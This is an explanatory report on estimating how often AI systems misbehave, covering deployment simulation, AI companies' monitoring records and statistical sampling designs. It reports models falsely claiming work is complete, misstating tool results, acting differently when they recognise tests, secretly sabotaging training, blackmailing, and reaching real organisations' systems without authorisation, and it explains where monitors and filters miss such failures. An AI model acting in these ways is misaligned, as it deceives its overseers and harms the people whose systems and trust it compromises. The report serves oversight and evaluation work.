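The researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from eligible conversations with an existing model. They delete everything after each sampled message and have a new, unreleased model write the next reply. If someone had asked the old model what could replace table salt, for example, the new model would answer the same question in the same context. Automated graders count how many of the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and the resulting rate is the forecast. After the new model's release, the same graders examine a sample of its real conversations to check the forecast.

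The study tracks 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and nine mostly cover deception and similar problems, such as a model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. It draws on about 1.3 million conversations with four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four.

For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests. Real users wrote these prompts, but OpenAI selected them because they had caused models to misbehave before. For nine harmful-content categories, the study gives both the test results and the rates in real use, and the gap is enormous. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4:

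| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 to 1 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 to 1 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 to 1 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 to 1 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 to 1 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

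An overseer couldn't correct the test results by dividing them all by the same number, because the ratio of test to real-use failure rates varies about twentyfold between types of failure. The ranking also changes, since sexual content was the most common of these failures in real use but was less common than harassment and graphic violence in the tests. The challenging prompts produced no failures for extremism or non-violent crime, although both occurred in real use.

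### Predicting what gets better or worse

Before a launch, an overseer may mainly want to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues looked at categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time.

Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the challenging prompts, pooled over three model releases. The simulation was right in five cases that the challenging prompts got wrong, and the reverse never happened. But three of the five concern extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no failures for any model and so gave no direction. The study counts these ties as wrong. Without them, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the challenging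 prompts seven out of ten, a much smaller advantage.

With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation was right 84% of the time for large changes across all tracked categories, many of which have no challenging-prompts test.

The forecasts of actual rates were also often useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which failures were common and which were rare would also achieve a high correlation.

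### Where the forecasts failed

An overseer could forecast without simulation by assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, forecasts from deployment simulation were no more accurate overall than this assumption.

The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real result was. If the graders flagged *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is:

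−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so the data provide no evidence that the simulation was the better forecaster. It beat "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. However, nobody knows before the launch which categories will change that much.

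Six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
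| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few large errors and successes largely determine the overall score. The forecast for invented facts was so poor that, without that category, the simulation would have beaten "no change". The forecast for tool results improved the score by almost as much as the forecast for invented facts worsened it.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An overseer who compared the forecast with the previous model's rate would have expected the behaviour to become much rarer, but its rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

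To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. This made the mix of conversations right, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the main problem was that the simulation used a different system to generate replies. They have since fixed this, but these results can't show how well the repaired version works.

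The history of the forecasts is also a reason for some caution. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later found two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both had made the simulation look better.

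| Version of the analysis | *p*-value against "no change" | *p*-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| After improving the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-value for the final comparison with challenging prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. To their credit, they published all three versions, and the table shows how much the conclusion depends on details that the headline leaves out.

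### Excluded conversations and automated graders

The researchers sampled uniformly, but only from the traffic they could use. They excluded people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees and software that connects to the models directly. The sample would therefore miss a hospital using a business account, or a patient who uploaded her blood-test results and asked what to do about them. If people choose temporary chats for embarrassing or frightening questions, the sample may also contain too few of the conversations that matter most to the health regulator.

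Automated graders based on GPT-5 produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after launch. A grader that misses subtle medical errors will miss them both before and after launch, so the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. Even rare false positives can inflate the figures. The graders flagged 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would report 5 per 100,000 even if the model never did this. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but the study doesn't give the error rates readers would need to adjust the figures.

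To check for deception, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, because a false statement may look the same whether the model made a mistake or had noted that it was untrue. This method will become less reliable if future models reveal less in their written reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

Red-team results can also differ from real use because models recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. For transcripts from deployment simulation, the rate was 5.1%, almost the same as for real conversations.

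A model that recognises a test may behave better, worse or no differently. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the training in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. But Lynch and colleagues report that an older Claude model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. So an overseer can't assume that red-team figures always exaggerate the danger.

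The problem is growing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Transformer reported that the model's outputs mention being tested much more often than its predecessor's, and that the testing organisation Apollo Research found its own tests of the model less informative as a result.

### What the simulation can't reach

Rare failures are the main gap. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too, with conversations in place of attacks. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only a 9.5% chance of containing it:

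1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A rarer failure could still happen many times a week in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The researchers designed it to find problems that occur in roughly three or more of every 100,000 replies, assuming that their automated audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. In a retrospective test, it found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. That result is the only evidence that the audit can discover a problem nobody was looking for.

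AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they change files, send messages and use other software. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses for coding agents, using 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's employees. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, an AI judge could barely tell simulated work from real work. Realism is necessary for a good forecast but doesn't guarantee one.

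Outsiders also lack the private conversations that OpenAI used. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. A regulator could therefore make a rough estimate from the public data without the company's cooperation. The method works much less well with WildChat for failures that involve tools or long tasks, which are uncommon in those older, mostly short conversations.

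### Choosing a method

Red-teaming is better than sampling real use when one successful attack would be enough to cause a disaster, when a failure is too rare to appear in a sample, or when the danger comes from people who will keep trying. For these purposes, testers should choose unusual prompts. A developer can also use a fixed set of attacks to check whether a fix worked, as long as the number of attempts and the judge stay the same.

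Deployment simulation is better for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter a known failure and whether that rate is about to change substantially. It also makes it easier to hold a company to its forecasts, because the company can publish them before a launch and compare them with the rates observed afterwards. The GPT-5.4 results suggest treating a forecast as a rough guide, comparing it with the previous model's rate, and looking for another explanation when the two differ greatly.

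The choice between red-team findings and real use may matter less for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often an AI judge found any problem in their replies to WildChat users, and compared this ranking with a published one based on Petri's invented scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Models that behave well in everyday conversations may also behave well under pressure. Alternatively, everyday weaknesses such as inventing facts may largely determine the Petri scores too, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about the most dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

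OpenAI describes deployment simulation as "a complement to, not a replacement for" red-teaming, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both tests with challenging prompts and a simulation based on employees' coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks and produced about half as many high-severity flags as for the previous model. That is encouraging for companies that want a coding agent, but the health regulator would need a simulation based on health conversations.

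She could ask the chatbot's developer for a simulation of ordinary use alongside its red-team results. If 100,000 simulated health conversations produced 20 dangerous answers, she could give her minister an estimated rate of one in 5,000, though grading errors and the kinds of conversations left out of the simulation could make that estimate inaccurate.

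## What AI companies' monitoring records show

Simulations forecast how an AI system will behave, but developers also keep records of how their systems have behaved. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from these records. Most of the figures concern AI agents working inside the company or taking tests, so the health regulator can't use them to estimate how often a public chatbot gives bad advice. But they show what a queue of flagged outputs can leave out, even at a company that looks hard for failures.

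### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the agents that write and run code for its own staff. The monitor, based on GPT-5.4, reads each agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning. More serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of sessions in its first five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

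These figures don't give a failure rate. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. If half of the alerts came from tests, the alert rate for real work falls to one in 40,000 sessions, and if 90% did, it falls to one in 200,000. Some of the remaining alerts may be false alarms, and the monitor may have missed other failures.

The missing 0.1% of traffic would be about 20,000 sessions. OpenAI said that it came mainly from bespoke or local setups, so these sessions may differ from the rest. Still, they would have to trigger alerts a thousand times as often as other sessions to add another 1,000 alerts. They are therefore unlikely to change a count of moderate failures much, though they could include a single catastrophic failure.

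A coverage figure also depends on which traffic the company counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put coverage of OpenAI's internal agent traffic before July 21 at roughly 75% to 94%. OpenAI's 99.9% figure was for coding agents, so the two may describe different agents.

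According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found others that nobody had reported. This does not show that the monitor caught every failure, because both it and the employees could have missed some. Suppose the agents failed 1,000 times, employees reported 40 of those failures, and the monitor caught the same 40 plus 160 more. The monitor would have caught every reported failure but only 20% of all failures.

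Employees report what they notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, and a monitor will probably catch those cases easily too. If an agent quietly does something it shouldn't and then describes its work convincingly, both the employee and the monitor may miss it, and a comparison of their reports will still show perfect agreement.

The number of employee reports also matters. If there were only five, a monitor that catches 55% of such failures would have a 5% chance of catching all five. With 20 reports, a monitor would need to catch 86% of such failures to have the same chance of catching all 20. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of failure that employees report.

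The comparison is better evidence about what share of failures employees report. In the example, they reported 40 of at least 200 failures, so their recall was at most 20%. A company that relied only on staff reports would have missed most of the failures it now knows about.

The absence of top-severity alerts is also hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's recall. If the monitor catches half of top-severity failures, finding none in 20 million sessions suggests a true rate below about one in 3.3 million. If it catches almost none, the true rate could be much higher. Staff can estimate recall with deliberate tests, but only for the failures they think of. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots. OpenAI reduces this risk by checking each session with several monitors, including older models.

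### Anthropic's searches of old transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic, which develops Claude, began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs where Claude could have reached the internet, the company found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

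Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its search, although the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything. Before the search, the incidents had produced no complaint that could have reached an overseer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's existing monitoring programme covered internal coding agents but largely left out evaluations, especially those built by other organisations. Staff monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, they generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

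The July search was incomplete. In September Anthropic reported that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting records for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the earliest one in the July report.

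Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access and kept 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's files don't contain hundreds of similar, easily recognised incidents, but weaker evidence about how often Claude fails or how many incidents remain undiscovered.

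To calculate a failure rate, an overseer would need the number of cybersecurity runs that actually had an open internet connection. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one per 69 million of the 481 million transcripts, but many of those transcripts came from settings where this kind of failure could hardly happen. Claude attacked a real system in 1% of the runs with an open connection if there were 700 of them, and in 0.01% if there were 70,000.

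Finding the four known incidents again also does not prove that the search had high recall. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The people who designed the wider search already knew what those incidents looked like, which made the test easier.

The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts. If one in 100 million of them contained an incident, there would be about five more incidents, which would more than double the total. A sample of a few thousand transcripts would almost certainly contain none of the five, but it could show whether the filter often misses internet access.

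The search also looked only for internet access, so it could easily miss an agent that misled its user or damaged files on an internal system. The phrase "no other cases of similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases. In August, Anthropic had already described models exploiting faults in their test environments without compromising anything outside them.

### Flags that people dismissed and filters that were off

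A suspicious case can be found and still not be counted. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using to train models, for problems such as broken tasks and rewards models could earn by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

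Those flags concerned training tasks, but the same mistake would distort the results from a queue of flagged outputs. Suppose a monitor flags 100 conversations, 40 of them are failures, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 20 of those. The overseer will hear of 20 failures and a precision of 20%, when the true precision is 40%. She might then raise the monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms, and so miss even more failures.

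An alert queue can also be empty because the classifiers were not running. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. The Next Web covered the gap under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An overseer who saw no alerts from those chats would have learned nothing about what they contained.

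### Rerunning an incident

Once a company has found an incident, it can recreate the situation and count how often a model fails in it. Anthropic did this with a simulated cybersecurity exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried the company most, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The rate was about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

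The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had recorded a lower rate for Mythos 5 in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models.

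Figures from routine monitoring are far lower still. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety document for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs).

| Record | Model | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, recreated incident | Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated run | About 80% |
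| Anthropic, recreated incident | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Simulated run | About 30% |
| Anthropic, on AISI's tests | Claude Mythos 5 | Test run with internet access | 21% (9 of 43) |
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior* | Claude Mythos Preview | Monitored completion | Under 0.01% |

These rates don't contradict each other. Anthropic based the recreated exercise on a case that had already gone wrong, which makes a high rate likely. AISI did not build its 43 runs around a known failure, but it still asked the model to attack something. With so few runs, the underlying rate in AISI's tests could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

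The monitoring figure is a rate per completion, and one long session can contain a thousand completions. If each had a 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, independently of the others, about 10% of such sessions would include at least one case. The figure also covers milder behaviour than that in the incidents, and leaves out anything the monitor missed.

Anthropic believes that the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running. The argument is sensible, but it isn't a measurement of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The 80% and 30% figures, like the rates from red-teaming in fictional workplaces, don't show how often the situation arises.

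Reruns are more useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same situation. The fall from 80% to 30% suggests that the newer models are safer in this exercise. But Anthropic cautions that they might behave differently on a real network, because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

The company also tested its safeguards on the incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and a second set of classifiers would have blocked two. A new offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the most worrying incident. Three cases are far too few to estimate recall, but the miss shows that the offline monitor can overlook a serious failure.

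### Months before anyone noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less severe cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories and judges that the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". It withholds the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

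One case that became public anyway was a false tip that Claude sent to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic took longer to find the cybersecurity incidents: about three months for the earliest incident in its July report and about seven for the one from January.

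Such delays make recent months look safer than they were. If ten incidents happen every month and each takes three months to find, a chart drawn today will show ten a month until three months ago and none since. An overseer could easily mistake this drop for the effect of a new safeguard. The average delay among known incidents is also probably shorter than the true average, because recent incidents that will take a year to find aren't yet counted.

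METR examined what Anthropic concluded from evidence of this kind. In August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent incidents and raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded to that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were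 one.

That last doubt affects how much a reassuring record should change an overseer's beliefs. Suppose she thinks low and high risk are equally likely, and that a low-risk company has a 90% chance of producing a reassuring record. If a high-risk company has a 10% chance of producing one, seeing such a record should raise her confidence that the company is low-risk from 50% to 90%. If a high-risk company has an 80% chance, her confidence should rise only to 53%.

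Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. But that version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What companies choose to disclose

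Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. A few weeks later, it redacted a different METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That report concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research, so it is not evidence about monitoring. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

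METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learn more from these disclosures than from a general warning that something is missing, which barely helped the students in the urn experiment. However, readers still can't check the conclusions against the evidence.

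Companies also decide what counts as an incident. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or refute. The records described here fit that complaint, since OpenAI counted alerts by severity, Anthropic counted cases of unauthorised access, and AISI counted runs with unsanctioned actions.

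OpenAI's count of zero top-severity alerts covers coding sessions, while Anthropic's four incidents came from cybersecurity tests, so comparing the two counts does not show whose models were safer. A record of coding sessions would not have included the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search, because that incident also happened during a test.

Even if two companies defined incidents identically, the one that searched harder would probably report more. Anthropic learned of its four incidents by going back through old transcripts, and a developer that had never done so could truthfully say it knew of none. Penalising companies for the number of incidents they disclose would give them a reason not to look. A regulator would do better to require every developer to search the same kinds of records over the same period, and to publish how much it searched alongside what it found.

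## Sampling designs that recover failure rates

A developer that searches harder will find more failures, but its count won't show how many remain in the records nobody read. To estimate that number, someone has to read a random sample of records.

In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 1,120 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations and reviewers confirmed 120 failures. The safety lead doesn't know about another 80 failures among the 998,880 conversations that the monitor passed. She can use several sampling designs to learn something about those 80, and the designs differ in what they estimate and how much reading they require. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, assumes that checking one AI flag on a food-benefit case takes five minutes and that a reviewer costs 40 dollars an hour. At those rates, reading 1,000 conversations would cost about 3,300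 dollars, or more if the transcripts are long.

### Simple random audits

In a random audit, people review cases drawn by chance from a stated population, whether or not a monitor flagged them. The simplest version gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all 1,000,000.

A small audit will probably find no failures when they are as rare as the chatbot's, but a clean sample still rules out high rates. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution to:

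(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If *n* cases contain no failures, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Missing data as data* credits this rule, called the *rule of three*, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Conversations read, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 dollars |
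| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 dollars |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 dollars |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 dollars |

The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a general formula for medical researchers who want to choose the confidence level.

The safety lead couldn't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, because the true rate is 1 in 5,000. Her 30,000 conversations would contain about six failures. Finding six would give her the right estimate, but with a 95% interval from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 2,300. To get within 20% of the true number of failures, she would have to read about a third of all the conversations.

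She should therefore decide before the audit what she will do if it finds failures. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* gives an example from drug research. The researchers planned to study 1,250 patients given the painkiller, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But they expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken the drug.

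She should also fix the sample size in advance. If she checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as she likes them, her bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for testers who want to stop early. After each test, they recalculate an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal an unsafe behaviour they haven't seen before, and they stop once the bound falls below a set threshold. The method limits the risk of stopping too soon, but it doesn't bound the rate of known failures.

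Small audits work much better when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff at AI companies still understand research that AI systems have done for them. If 25% of the work would fail such a check, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. The safety lead would have to read about 23,000 conversations to have the same chance of finding one of the chatbot's failures.

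### What a clean result is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a test that finds no failures should change someone's beliefs. One example is a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Before the test, an overseer considers it equally likely that the model's failure rate on such prompts is 1% or 0.5%. If all 520 prompts produce safe answers, her belief in the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 7%. But if the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower it only to about 44%, because neither rate would produce many failures in 520 attempts.

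If the candidate failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five failures. An overseer who received only the transcript of that one failure would probably become more worried, even though the full result should reassure her.

These figures all assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before they draw anything from a count of zero. If reviewers catch only some failures, the sample has to be larger:

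n ≈ 3 ÷ (rate to rule out × reviewers' recall)

If reviewers catch 80% of failures, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 37,500 conversations with no failures found, instead of 30,000. If they catch only 70%, as the Boston radiologists did when cancers were rare, it takes about 43,000.

### Sample sizes for transcript review

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that search transcripts of AI agents for signs that a test is flawed, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They used the reasoning above to work out how many transcripts they would need to read for three purposes.

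| Purpose | Approximate sample |
|---|---|
| Rule out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts | 75 clean transcripts read by people, or 120 by a scanner |
| Estimate how common a flaw is | 200 transcripts |
| Estimate the scanner's recall | 100 confirmed flaws |

The figures of 75 and 120 follow from the formula above, assuming recall of 80% for people and 50% for scanners. A sample of 200 transcripts gives a margin of error below five percentage points if the true rate is under 10%.

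These numbers don't apply to rare failures, especially when measuring recall. Collecting 100 examples of a flaw takes about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain it, but 500,000 at the chatbot's rate. Mohl and colleagues had trouble reaching 100 examples even after oversampling transcripts their scanners had flagged, so their recall estimates have wide margins of error.

An overseer often doesn't know how common a failure is before she starts sampling. In *You Get What You Sample*, a paper on website security, Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026) propose checking a random 2% of cases, then doubling the sample until the estimate is precise and stops changing much. They tested this rule on security flaws whose true rates they had already measured. For common and moderately common flaws, sampling typically stopped after 4% to 16% of the websites, and at least 98% of the estimates were within 5% of the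 true rate. For a rare flaw in a list of 100,000 sites, the rule required checking every site. Applying it with the same tolerance to the chatbot would also mean reading all 1,000,000 conversations, so the safety lead would have to accept a less precise estimate.

### Random samples from the wrong frame

A *sampling frame* is the set of cases from which someone can draw a sample. A random audit estimates the failure rate within its frame, which may differ from the rate the overseer wants to know.

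Zhang and colleagues measured how large this error can be. They checked 500,000 popular web domains and 24.8 million sites from Common Crawl, a much broader archive of the web. Estimates from random samples of the popular domains soon settled on the correct rate for those domains. The same estimates were about 30% too low on average for the broader archive and up to 19.6 percentage points off, and larger samples did not close the gap.

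No single correction would have fixed the estimates, because some problems were more common in the archive and others were more common on popular domains. Errors in how sites label their content affected 16.4% of sites in the archive but only 0.4% of popular domains. Weak protection against injected content affected 15% of sites in the archive and 24% of popular domains.

A chatbot developer's sampling frame can have the same fault if it leaves out temporary chats, as OpenAI's simulation did. If 100,000 of the 1,000,000 conversations are temporary chats that the company cannot read, and 110 of the 200 failures happen there, the other 900,000 conversations contain 90 failures, or 1 in 10,000. The safety lead could read all 900,000 and still report half the true rate.

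She could ask people who use temporary chats for permission to read some of them, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. At the least, she can report what the sampling frame excludes and roughly how much use that represents.

### Stratified audits with weighting

Simple random audits ignore the monitor's score for each conversation, which is useful information. If the threshold is 80, a conversation that scored 70 is more likely to be a failure than one that scored 3. A *stratified audit* divides the conversations into groups, or strata, and samples some more heavily than others.

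Of the 80 unseen failures, let 60 be among 20,000 conversations with middle scores and 20 among the 978,880 with low scores. The safety lead doesn't know this. She has reviewed everything the monitor flagged, and now adds random samples of 2,000 middle-score and 3,000 low-score conversations. This is a typical result:

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Conversations each review represents | Estimated failures |
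|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,120 | 1,120 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Middle scores | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Low scores | 978,880 | 3,000 | 0 | 326 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 6,120 | 126 | – | 180 |

To estimate the failure rate, she has to weight each failure by the number of conversations it represents. One in ten middle-score conversations entered the sample, so each of the six failures found among them counts as ten. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because the weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection. The weighted total is 180, close to the true 200. Dividing the 126 failures by the 6,120 reviews would instead give a rate of 2%, about 100 times too high.

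The new reading costs about 17,000 dollars. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-score group, where she found no failures in 3,000 conversations. By the rule of three, that result still allows a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 979 failures among the group's 978,880 conversations. She found six failures in 2,000 middle-score conversations, which is compatible with about 22 to 130 failures in the middle-score group as a whole. Together, these limits put the total number of failures between 142 and about 1,230, with at least 90% confidence.

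Most of the uncertainty comes from low-score conversations, because there are many of them and she has read few. Each one she reads represents 326 others, so a single failure would have added 326 to her estimate. Reviewing another 2,000 middle-score conversations would lower the upper limit by only about 25, while reviewing another 2,000 low-score ones, and again finding no failures, would lower it by about 390.

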